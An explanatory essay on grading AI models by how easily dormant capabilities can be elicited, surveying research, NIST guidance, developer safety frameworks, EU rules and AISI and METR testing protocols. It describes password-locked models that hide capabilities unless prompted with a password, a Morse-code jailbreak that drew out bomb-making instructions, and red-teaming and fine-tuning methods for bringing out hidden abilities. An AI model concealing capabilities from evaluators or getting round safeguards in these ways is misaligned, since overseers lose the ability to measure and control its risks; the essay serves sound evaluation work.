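# Grading AI models by how easily their dormant capabilities can be brought out

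## What a dormant capability is and what the grade measures

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. Its developer first trains it on an enormous body of writing (pretraining) and then usually trains it further to follow instructions and work through problems (post-training). People test what the model can do by, for example, giving it five hundred mathematics problems and counting how many it gets right. The count depends on the test conditions as well as the model. The same model may get twice as many right if the tester rewords the questions, adds a few solved problems to the prompt or trains it for another hour.

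Researchers call an ability that appears only after some small change of this kind *latent* or *dormant*, and they call bringing it out *elicitation*. An elicitation grade would sort models by how much elicitation they need. No such scale seems to be in general use, although researchers have measured several quantities that could serve as a basis for one.

### Equal scores, unequal models

Two models with the same test score can differ greatly in how much a little adaptation would improve them. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, small models of similar size from Alibaba and Meta. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target (e.g. make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4). Both models did about equally badly at first. Both then went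 through the same reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a program rewards the successful ones. This training ran for 250 steps, with four attempts per puzzle. At around step 30, Qwen's answers grew much longer and more accurate. At the end, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

No one could have predicted this from the starting scores. The answers themselves were more informative, since Qwen's already contained a good deal of checking and backtracking, while Llama's contained little. So the researchers first trained Llama on sample solutions that showed these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama kept up with Qwen, even when the sample solutions ended in wrong answers. When the samples were padded with meaningless filler instead, Llama scored roughly 30 to 35%. Its first result therefore reflected the particular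 training recipe as much as the model.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can train further. In testing, the model was no help with a dangerous laboratory task. A malicious user may need very little training data to bring out the ability if it is dormant, but if it is absent, he has to supply the expertise himself through the training data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can start from the same score, and that a dormant capability may be within reach of people with limited resources. The distinction also matters to a firm that wants a model to sort its contracts, though here a dormant capability is desirable. If two models do the job equally badly today, the firm should prefer the one that a few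 dozen examples would fix.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have drawn latent capabilities out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a joint statement by researchers, mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code. This was discovered only after the system's release. Presumably the model already had the knowledge, and training to refuse had hidden it. The statement adds that current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

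### Dormant or absent, elicited or taught

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it. A dormant capability is competence without performance. Because it is unclear what trying amounts to in a language model, testers in practice replace it with a procedure they can carry out, in which they adapt the model a little and observe the result.

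A capability is dormant in a model if it does not appear under ordinary prompting but people can bring it out with little adaptation. It is absent if no such small adaptation would work. Elicitation brings out a capability the model already has, while teaching is training that gives the model one it lacked. For example, a model whose pretraining included millions of pages of French might answer every question in English. One line of instruction, or a handful of French replies to imitate, will get it to answer in French. This is elicitation, because a handful of replies is too little to teach a language. If the pretraining had included no French, the new data would have to teach the model the language.

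In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) relied on the same contrast when they trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether code does what the user wanted, so its supervisor only needs to elicit that knowledge rather than teach it.

Researchers differ on how much intervention a capability can need and still count as dormant. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) bring out reasoning by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activity while it runs. They count a capability as latent if steering or a prompt can elicit it, and as absent if it takes explicit training. Donoway and colleagues hold that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) can also elicit a latent capability. The wider usage suits a grade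 better because anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it, and doing so can be very cheap.

There is also direct evidence that the narrow line is in the wrong place. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) hid capabilities in models so that they appeared only when the prompt contained a password. Simple prompting often fails to bring out a model's full capabilities, but fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring out everything the lock had hidden. A tester who had no password and did not fine-tune might well have concluded that a model lacked capabilities it had.

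However the terms are defined, it is sometimes unclear whether training taught a model something or elicited what it could already do. Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on sample solutions and found that wrong solutions worked as well as right ones, which suggests that the samples did not supply the arithmetic. But Llama had shown few signs of checking its work before this training, so one could fairly say that the samples taught it to check, and that checking brought out the arithmetic. Donoway and colleagues hope to separate such cases by counting the bits of information that a model absorbs in training.

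### Ways of adapting a model

The lightest intervention is to change the prompt, the text that the model receives. A user can ask for step-by-step reasoning, describe the task more fully, or include a few solved examples before the new problem. Researchers call this last method in-context learning. The name is slightly misleading, because the model's weights don't change and the effect lasts only as long as the examples remain in the prompt.

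Someone with enough control over the model can also write the first words of its answer. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, did this with Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had been pretrained but not post-trained. They started each answer with the same two tokens, which are words or fragments of text. The first was a full stop with two line breaks, and the second was "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

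Other methods change the weights. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects inputs paired with good outputs and trains the model to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, not good outputs to copy. However, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, it can amplify only behaviour that already appears in successful attempts, so there is nothing to reward if the model never succeeds.

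Either kind of training can use an adapter, a small add-on that the developer trains while keeping the original weights frozen. In LoRA, the best-known method, the adapter amounts to less than 1% of the model's parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, treat prompts, small data sets and adapters as ways of writing a short program that does the task when given access to the model. All three can then be compared in a single unit.

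Finally, evaluators can leave the model and prompt unchanged and add tools or computation. A model that fails a test may pass it with a calculator, a search engine or the means to run code, though the grade then measures the model and its tools together. Using more computation when the model runs also works. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many attempts and a program can pick the most common answer. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, classifies the whole range of methods, from careful prompts to external tools, as elicitation.

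### Speed, cost and reliability

"Easy to elicit" can mean that eliciting a capability is fast, takes few resources, or usually works. Any of these can be true without the others, though people conflate them.

Speed can be measured in training steps or in hours, but the two aren't interchangeable because a step takes longer on a bigger model. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), the experimenters fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on reasoning written either as a conversation or as a monologue, then trained both versions on Countdown by reinforcement learning. At step 40, the conversation version had reached about 38% and the monologue version 28%. With Llama-3.2-3B, the difference came later and was larger, at 40% against about 18% by step 150. The problems and correct answers were identical in both conditions, so measured speed depends on the training route as well as the model.

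Bringing out a dormant capability can take data, computation, money and skill. The grade depends on whether one counts the resources needed to find a method or only those needed to use it. Using the two opening tokens takes almost nothing, apart from somewhat longer answers. To find them, Wang and colleagues drew up 20 candidate openings and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems for every candidate, or 9,600 answers in all. That is still modest, but it is much more than using the tokens requires, and it leaves out the skill of the people who thought of looking. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the work of producing it. For a risk assessment, this is reasonable once a method is public, because others can then use it without having to find it. Before that, it understates what an attacker would need.

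Reliability includes both how often an attempt at adaptation succeeds, across different runs and operators, and how often the adapted model then answers correctly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives? (2026)* sets a minimum probability of correct answers to distinguish stable capability from lucky guesses. The right minimum depends on the use. A model that is right once in fifty tries may be good enough if a program can check its answers automatically, but it is useless for medical advice. Whether the adaptation itself succeeds depends a lot on the resources available to the operator. Greenblatt and Roger conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when the model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who would have to write them.

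Combining all this into one letter or number requires deciding how to weigh speed against reliability, and different users would weigh them differently. Four failures in five can be acceptable to an attacker but not to a hospital.

### How much of the gap an adaptation closes

To compare adaptations one needs a common scale for their results. Burns and colleagues introduced one called *performance gap recovered*. Adjusted to the present purpose, it is

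performance gap recovered = (adapted score − unadapted score) ÷ (best known score − unadapted score).

Suppose a model scores 20% on a task as it stands, the best score anyone has got from it is 80%, and ten worked examples raise its score to 65%. The examples have closed 45 points of the 60-point gap, or 75%.

The adjustment is to the bottom of the scale. Burns and colleagues set it at the score of the weak model that supplied the labels, because they wanted to know how far a strong model would outperform its supervisor. For elicitation, the natural starting point is the model's own unadapted score, so *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures from the pretrained model up to the same model after full fine-tuning.

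The top of the scale is less secure, because the best known score can change. If somebody later gets 95% out of the model in the example, the same ten examples will have recovered only 60% of the gap. With reinforcement learning as the ceiling for Olmo-3-7B, the two opening tokens recovered 36 points of a 33-point gap, or 109%, which only means that the ceiling was too low. Balasubramanian and colleagues used steering alone to raise a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 61.1% to 71.3% on a set of mathematics questions, above the 67.8% its post-trained version scored. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment (2024)* warns that the measure fails if the starting score is above the supposed ceiling.

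The percentage is also misleading when the gap is small. Closing three quarters of a two-point gap is a gain of a point and a half, which could easily be noise. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities (2026)*, pretrained models already come close to what post-training can achieve on tests of knowledge, but fall well short on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

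For these reasons, a grade also needs a *target score*, the performance at which the capability counts as brought out. The *elicitation cost* is the least adaptation found so far that reaches that score on a stated task, measured in a stated unit. The model in the example has an elicitation cost of ten worked examples for a target of 65%. Its cost for a target of 80% would be different, and the example does not give it.

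### Why a measured cost is an upper bound

Because the grade is based on the easiest method found so far, further research can only lower the estimate of how much effort is needed. If ten examples reliably bring a model to 65%, then ten are enough, but nine examples or a well-chosen sentence in the prompt might also be enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a strict version of this for their own measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with the model's help. No general procedure can compute that length. Any working program sets an upper limit on it, but a shorter one may still be found.

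Wang and colleagues show how far such a figure can fall without any change to the model's weights. In their training runs, fixing the two tokens gave Olmo-3-7B about the same accuracy as 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Before this discovery, someone who had tested only reinforcement learning would have recorded 100 steps as the training needed to reach that accuracy, with no known reason to doubt that figure.

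A single success with little effort, if others can repeat it, establishes that a capability is easy to elicit, but a finding that it is hard to elicit is always provisional. How much repeated failures count as evidence depends on who was trying and how. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, frames the practical question as whether the testers are more capable than the adversaries they stand in for.

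Rankings also partly reflect how much time researchers have spent on each model. If a hundred teams have worked on one model and two on another, the popular model's capabilities will tend to measure as easier to bring out. Llama looked much less promising than the model it was compared with under Gandhi and colleagues' original recipe, but one extra round of training removed the difference.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can accept this because, as Redwood Research notes, the developer can rerun its tests as methods improve and respond if the results get worse. Once the weights are public, the developer can still rerun the tests but can't withdraw the model.

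## Existing classifications that depend on ease of elicitation

No regulator, standards body or developer seems to have adopted a scale that grades models by how easily people can bring out their dormant capabilities. Researchers have a scheme with two classes, elicited and taught, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sorts failures by whether better elicitation could fix them. Governments and companies do classify models by how dangerous they are, and ease of elicitation can affect the classification. It usually appears as a vague word in a definition or as a condition of testing.

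### "Easily modified" in American policy

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, defined a *dual-use foundation model* as one with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. The model must also be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical or biological weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards agency, keeps the full wording in its glossary.

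The words after "or" extend the definition to dormant capabilities. A model that fails every test of weapons chemistry at release still meets the definition if someone could easily make it pass. A model with safeguards meant to stop users from exploiting the dangerous ability also meets it, so a developer can't avoid the label by training the model to refuse.

But the definition doesn't specify how to measure "easily". If one model needs 50 training examples to become dangerous and another needs 50,000, the definition gives no way to tell whether both are easy to modify or only the first. It also doesn't specify who is doing the modifying, and a job that takes a specialist an afternoon may be beyond most other people. Two experts could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the definition covers a model. Any threshold that officials picked in 2023 might have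 gone out of date quickly, but they could have left the threshold to an agency and specified a procedure for measuring ease, and they did neither.

The definition does set a number for size, so it excludes a model with three billion parameters, like those Gandhi and colleagues trained on Countdown, however easily that model could be made dangerous. Size and ease of elicitation are separate properties, and a grader who wanted to measure the second would have to drop the size requirement. The grader would also have to separate models that already show a dangerous capability from those that need some adaptation first, which the definition joins with "or".

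President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month NIST released a second draft of its voluntary advice to developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which kept the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" in its statement of scope. That draft seems to be the latest version. NIST (2026) still listed it as a current draft in March 2026, but the list also included the first draft, from July 2024, so the listing is weak evidence that anyone is still working on the document.

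NIST's advice on testing is more useful to a grader than the definition. NIST advises evaluators to push the model's score as high as they can by changing the prompts, adding software around the model or fine-tuning it. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the result. NIST gives similar advice about red teams, which developers ask to attack their systems before real attackers do. The developer should compare the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a likely attacker. If the red team has less, the developer can compensate by giving it extra access to the model or breaking the task into easier parts.

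NIST also advises developers to find the minimum level of access at which the red team succeeds. The levels range from limited use through a company's interface to possession of the code and weights. This is close to an elicitation grade, since a model that can be exploited with prompts alone is easier to exploit than one that can be exploited only with the weights. NIST intends the comparison for testing safeguards, but a grader could apply it to any dormant capability. The scale would be rough, because someone with the weights might need ten training examples or a million, and both cases would fall in the same class.

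To make finer distinctions, a grader would need the records that NIST wants developers to keep of the red team's resources, access and time in each exercise. The grader can then work out what each success required. NIST does not say how much a developer should allow for the gap between its own effort and an attacker's, and that allowance would be hard to set without data on how scores rise with effort.

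To save money, NIST suggests that developers consider using cheap automated tests for a first indication that a model lacks dangerous capabilities, and go on to costlier tests if the results are inconclusive or worrying. This is sensible when a capability is plainly visible or plainly absent, but it could undermine the rest of NIST's advice when a capability is dormant. In that case, a cheap test with ordinary prompts will give a clear and reassuring result, and the developer may never run the tests that would have brought the capability out. The first round of testing therefore needs some elicitation too, even if only a few worked examples and a short run of fine-tuning.

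### How developers' safety frameworks treat effort

After an AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. A framework typically sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company will put in place when a model crosses one. To show that a model is below a threshold, the company has to test it, and a test done with little effort could make almost any model look safe. The usual remedy is to ask testers to put as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers could.

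The framework fixes the effort and measures what the model can do, whereas grading by ease of elicitation fixes the target score and measures how much effort the model needs to reach it. The two methods can sort the same models quite differently. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50% on a test of laboratory planning, and the company assumes that attackers could obtain up to 1,000 training examples. Model A reaches 50% after 20 examples, model B after 900 and model C after 1,100, while model D falls short even after 100,000. The framework puts A and B above the threshold and C and D below it. But B and C need similar numbers of examples, and attackers would find A far easier to exploit than B. If the company later decides that attackers could obtain 1,200 examples, C crosses the threshold although the model hasn't changed.

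Testers could serve both purposes by recording the score at several levels of effort instead of only at the highest. The company would then know which side of the threshold a model is on and how close it is. This matters because thresholds should include a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities arise unexpectedly, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. In the example, C's margin is 100 examples and D's is at least 99,000.

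In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria range from information security to board oversight, so Anthropic's 34% is not a score for elicitation. The assessment covered the companies' written commitments, which may differ from what their testers do.

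Their more specific findings bear on whether anyone could enforce a promise to match attackers' effort. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". The median score was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the assessment that covers these matters. A hypothetical company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 39% on this part, less than on any other. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the industry may still be developing the methods needed for this work.

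A promise to match "relevant actors" has the same weakness as "easily modified" unless the company names the actors and estimates what they could spend. The wording may soon matter in court, because California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. It is still unclear what would count as a violation, but an auditor can check a promise of 1,000 training examples' worth of effort on a stated task much more easily than a promise of an appropriate amount of effort.

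### When fine-tuning gets cheaper

A company's estimate of what attackers can do also goes out of date. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that a model with public weights can become more hazardous after release simply because fine-tuning gets cheaper. By hazard they mean how severe and common the sources of harm are. Risk also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are to them.

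Costs can fall because the work takes less computation or memory. For example, the adapter method LoRA cut the number of parameters developers had to train in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without hurting performance. Other researchers combined LoRA with quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision, and needed only a fifteenth of the memory for fine-tuning. People can also share the cost, so that each person pays less even if the total rises. A group might train a model across its members' computers, or one member might fine-tune a model for a language while another fine-tunes one for a task, and they could then merge the two into a model that does the task in that language.

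To show why this could increase hazard, Chan and colleagues consider small groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. The groups' motives don't depend on the price of fine-tuning, so the benefit they expect from an attack stays the same. Attacking may become easier, because a fine-tuned model can coach them through the difficult parts. But it also becomes riskier, because governments and others can use cheap fine-tuning to watch such groups or to retaliate. Chan and colleagues judge that the help to attackers outweighs the added risk. If they are right, more groups will find an attack worthwhile, though many still won't.

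The argument is weakest in judging which effect is larger, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. Defenders might gain so much that total harm falls even if the number of attacks rises. In cybersecurity, for example, they could use better models to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. Chan and colleagues also thought that the models of 2023 were not yet much help with chemical weapons, and they were unsure whether attackers could get suitable training data. Scarce data may be less of an obstacle if the capability is dormant, as it was in Greenblatt and Roger's password-locked models, but Chan and colleagues do not distinguish dormant capabilities from absent ones.

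The unit of a grade determines whether the grade can change while the model's weights stay the same. Suppose that bringing out a capability takes 200 examples and $300 of rented hardware, and that a more efficient method then cuts the memory needed to a fifteenth. The hardware may now cost much less, which would change a grade in dollars, but the model still needs 200 examples, so a grade in examples stays the same. Dollars are closer to what an attacker cares about, so they suit a risk assessment, but a dollar figure is nearly useless without a date. A count of examples stays meaningful for longer, though a better training method can still reduce it.

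The paper also suggests where the hard end of a scale might lie. Among possible defences, Chan and colleagues cite a proof of concept that aims to make fine-tuning a model for one harmful task as difficult as training a new model from random weights. If such a defence worked perfectly, an attacker would save nothing by starting from the existing model. A grader could count a capability as absent when bringing it out costs as much as training from scratch, and express smaller costs as a fraction of that amount. This would make tasks of very different difficulty easier to compare. But for most interesting tasks, nobody knows what training from scratch would cost, and finding out would be expensive.

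### Tiers of harm and distance to harm

An attack that takes fewer resources is more likely, and risk tiers depend partly on likelihood. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2025 discussion in which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards standard tiers for advanced AI. Each tier is a band of expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and has protections attached to it. In the paper's illustration, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable.

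Ease of elicitation affects a model's risk tier because it affects the likelihood of harm, but it is only one input. A model that readily writes convincing spam might belong in a low tier, while a model whose knowledge of pathogens takes weeks of skilled work to bring out might belong in a high one. A reader therefore can't infer ease of elicitation from the tier alone. To assign a tier, a risk manager would first need the elicitation grade, and would combine it with estimates of how many people want to cause the harm and how much damage they could do.

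Caputo and colleagues do say when a released system should change tier. An old system can become dangerous if somebody discovers a new jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) or a way to improve the model with extra software or more computation when it runs. Developers and regulators could hardly retest every old model after each discovery, so Caputo and colleagues propose grouping similar models and testing one from each group. They suggest that models trained on similar amounts of data and computation probably respond alike to new techniques, although someone would have to confirm this first.

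Grouping models by size and starting score can be misleading. In the Countdown experiment, Qwen and Llama would have fallen into the same group, but they responded very differently to the same training. The resources that past elicitation required might be a better basis for grouping, since they reflect how a model has responded to adaptation before. Even an organisation that sorts its models by expected harm could use the grades this way.

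The memo also recommends safety buffers, so that measurement error does not put a borderline system in too low a tier. Elicitation grades need a similar buffer. The measured effort is only an upper bound on the effort required, so it makes sense to put a model near the boundary between two grades in the easier one.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, proposes classifying an actor (a person or group) in a particular scenario. It compares the actor's existing expertise, money and equipment to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. A harmful outcome becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a gate, whose height represents how hard the outcome is to achieve. The essay recommends that evaluators measure how much closer the model brings a given actor to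 the gate.

Two results reported by CSIS show that strong performance by a model doesn't necessarily lead to the outcome people fear. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a 153-person laboratory trial with models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether participants completed a multistage procedure. A model could receive the grade for easiest elicitation on writing protocols and still leave a novice unable to carry one out. A trained biologist with a laboratory might get much more from the same model, which is one reason to object to grading a model without considering its users and their resources.

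CSIS recommends tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without the model. A grader could use these four classes and report separately how hard the capability is for each to elicit. If an expert can bring out a capability with ten examples but no novice has managed it, a single figure would hide that difference, which matters most to a risk assessment.

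### The size of a modification

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use the size of a modification to decide who is responsible for a model. As a rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modification if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. This threshold classifies modifications, and it has the advantage that a company can often work out beforehand whether it will exceed it.

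However, the amount of computation used is a poor guide to how easily a capability can be brought out. For a model with 100 billion parameters whose original training used 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold for a modification would be 10²⁵. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, by the usual rule of thumb, so one pass through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each would use about 6 × 10¹⁷. That is about 17 million times less than the threshold, yet it may be enough to bring out a dormant capability. Using the two opening tokens that Wang and colleagues found for Olmo-3-7B requires no training.

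A company could also cross the line without bringing out any dormant capability, for example by using a huge amount of computation to teach a model languages it had never seen. A large modification may therefore mean that a capability was hard to bring out, that it was absent, or that the company was doing something else. A grader can borrow the Commission's idea of dividing the computation used for an adaptation by the computation used for the original training, which would allow comparisons between models of different sizes. The boundaries between grades would have to be far below a third, because a boundary at a third would put almost everything that counts as elicitation into a single class.

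## Fixing the task, the actor and the effort before measuring

Before measuring how easily a capability can be brought out, an evaluator has to settle six things: the capability and its test tasks, the target score, the actor whose effort the test imitates, that actor's access to the model, the data the actor has, and the budget. A report that a capability took fifty examples to bring out means little on its own, because the number would change with an easier test, a higher target score, a more skilled operator or a different kind of access to the model.

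### The six choices

The first thing to fix is the capability being graded. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), through which nine countries and the European Union share testing methods. It recommends defining the capability precisely, listing what the definition leaves out, and measuring its components separately. If a translation test also requires a strict output format and scores the two together, ten examples may fix the format without improving the translation, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that translation was easy to elicit. The tasks should also be new to the model, because a model that saw the answers in training can recite them, which makes the capability look easier to bring out than it is.

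Evaluators should base the target score on how the model will be used. Raising the target never reduces the effort needed to reach it, since any adaptation that reaches 80% has also reached 70%, but it can increase that effort enormously. Suppose a model scores 48% with ten examples and 55% with a thousand. Ten examples are enough to reach a target of 45%, but reaching 50% may take a thousand. An evaluator who sets the target after seeing these scores can therefore choose the model's grade. Evaluators should choose the scoring rule with the same care, because counting the best of ten attempts can make a weak model pass. A model that answers correctly one time in five has about an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten independent attempts right.

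After fixing the task, the evaluator chooses the actor who will try to bring out the capability. The AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes malicious actors by their technical ability to apply elicitation methods, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. The same three properties can describe a harmless user, such as a small firm that wants its letters translated. Strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, an excellent programmer who knows no Faroese can't judge a Faroese translation. Developers who promise to match the resources of likely attackers also have to choose an actor, whether or not they write the choice down.

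The actor may be limited to sending prompts, or may also be able to use the developer's fine-tuning service or download the full weights. Someone with the weights and enough hardware can do whatever the others can, so wider access never increases the effort needed to bring out a capability. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the pretraining data of open protein models worked as a safeguard, but that its effect did not necessarily last after fine-tuning. A grade for prompt-only users could therefore be badly wrong for people who have the weights, although in this case fine-tuning may be teaching the model what the filter removed rather than bringing out a dormant capability.

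The same model can be easy to elicit for an actor who has good demonstrations and nearly impossible for one who can only score the model's answers. A few good demonstrations were often enough for the password-locked models. With scoring alone, the actor depends on the model sometimes succeeding by itself. Four attempts at each of 250 problems will produce a hundred rewarded answers on average if the model succeeds once in ten attempts, but only one if it succeeds once in a thousand.

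Finally, the budget sets when the search ends. It should cover working hours, money and computation, and evaluators should state whether it includes the search for a method or only the method's use. If a $100 search fails, they can report only that the cost is above $100 for that search, because a larger one might still succeed. Limits on computation also affect results, and AISI found that raising them changes the capability that testers measure in AI agents.

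### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, after finding that its teams' methods were inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

The researchers first measure a baseline, the score against which they will judge any improvement. A carelessly measured baseline makes elicitation look more effective than it is. In the earlier case, ten worked examples raised a model's score from 20% to 65%, and the performance gap recovered was 75%. If a clumsy prompt had put the baseline at 5%, that figure would have been 80%.

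They then choose a type of analysis, which presumably means deciding how to compare the results before collecting them, and run a pilot study to find faults while they are still easy to fix. They also have to keep test answers out of the material they use for elicitation and consider whether that material resembles the test. If the examples come from news reports and the test consists of medical leaflets, a poor score may reflect the mismatch more than how hard the capability is to bring out.

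AISI calls the next part craft. The researchers look for egregious failures and fix them, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including step-by-step reasoning. AISI wants them to exhaust these techniques, but there is always another prompt to try, so in practice they have to stop when the budget runs out.

At the end of AISI's protocol, researchers report what failed as well as what worked, in a common format, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. Failed attempts are also useful to a grader because the measured effort is only an upper bound on the effort needed, and they show how hard anyone looked for an easier method. AISI designed the protocol to find out how much a model can do, so a grader would also have to record how much effort each improvement took.

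### Why tuning and scoring need separate tasks

An evaluator who tries many methods and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. Suppose each of 100 prompts would get half of all possible tasks right. On a test of 100 tasks, chance gives each prompt's score a standard deviation of five points. If the scores vary independently, the best prompt will score around 62 or 63%. On new tasks, that prompt will score about 50%. Fine-tuning can be worse, because the model may memorise the answers.

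This error is serious for a grade because a demonstrated success is supposed to give a firm upper bound on the effort needed to reach the target. If the success was partly luck, the effort needed may be higher than the effort recorded, and the bound would then be wrong.

NAAIMES suggests dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap, and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for the details. The evaluator uses two to five tasks for trying things out by hand, another 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, which is calculated only after tuning has ended. These shares are a rule of thumb. The absolute number of tasks is usually what matters, so an evaluator with a very large collection can tune on a smaller share of it.

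An evaluator can also understate how much data a method requires by leaving out the tasks used to tune it. If an evaluator uses 750 tasks with known answers to choose the best ten examples for a prompt, the finished method needs only ten, but an actor who had only ten examples could not have found it. Unless somebody has published the method, the count should include the tuning tasks, for a total of 760.

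### METR's classes of failure

AISI's instruction to fix egregious failures doesn't specify which failures count as egregious. METR's *Resources*, a collection of tasks, software and advice for testing models that work on their own, includes elicitation guidelines from 2024 that address this. METR hoped a small, experienced team could carry out the guidelines within a month.

The evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model enough to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best available software. Then they run it on a development set, used for tuning, and sort its failures into three classes.

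A *spurious* failure has little to do with the underlying ability. A small amount of training, a change to the surrounding software or a bug fix will remove it, and the fix must also work on nearly every other kind of task. Examples include refusals on ethical grounds and faulty software that cuts off the instructions. A *real* failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A *tradeoff* is easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may cause problems on others. For example, if a model runs out of time checking its work, the evaluators can tell it to hurry, but it may then make mistakes on tasks that need the checking.

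The evaluators keep improving the model on the development set until they have removed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure, or at least the five most important causes. Then they run the final test. If a spurious failure occurs in the final test, they may fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. They try to overcome real failures on the development set but don't correct any that appear in the final test. They can treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

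The three classes of failure form a rough scale of elicitation effort. Spurious failures take little effort to remove everywhere, tradeoffs take little effort to remove for one purpose, and the effort needed to remove real failures is unknown. Suppose two models each score 60% on 100 tasks. The first model's 40 failures are 30 spurious, six tradeoffs and four real, while the second's are five spurious, five tradeoffs and 30 real. General repairs might raise the first model's score to 90% but the second's only to 65%.

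These estimates depend on judgement. If ten of the first model's supposedly spurious failures are real, repairs will take it to 80%, and the evaluators will have graded it as easier to elicit than it is. If ten of the second model's supposedly real failures are spurious, it can reach 75%, and they will have missed a capability that was easy to bring out. METR warns of both errors. A model that answers in Danish when asked for Faroese, a related language with far fewer speakers, may have misread the request, which a clearer instruction will fix, or it may hardly know any Faroese. The evaluator can find out by changing the instruction and rerunning the task.

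This is why a grader should avoid METR's option of counting a spurious failure as a success. When a model refuses a task, nobody knows whether it would have succeeded until it attempts the task. Repairing the fault and rerunning the task shows whether the model succeeds and how much effort the repair took.

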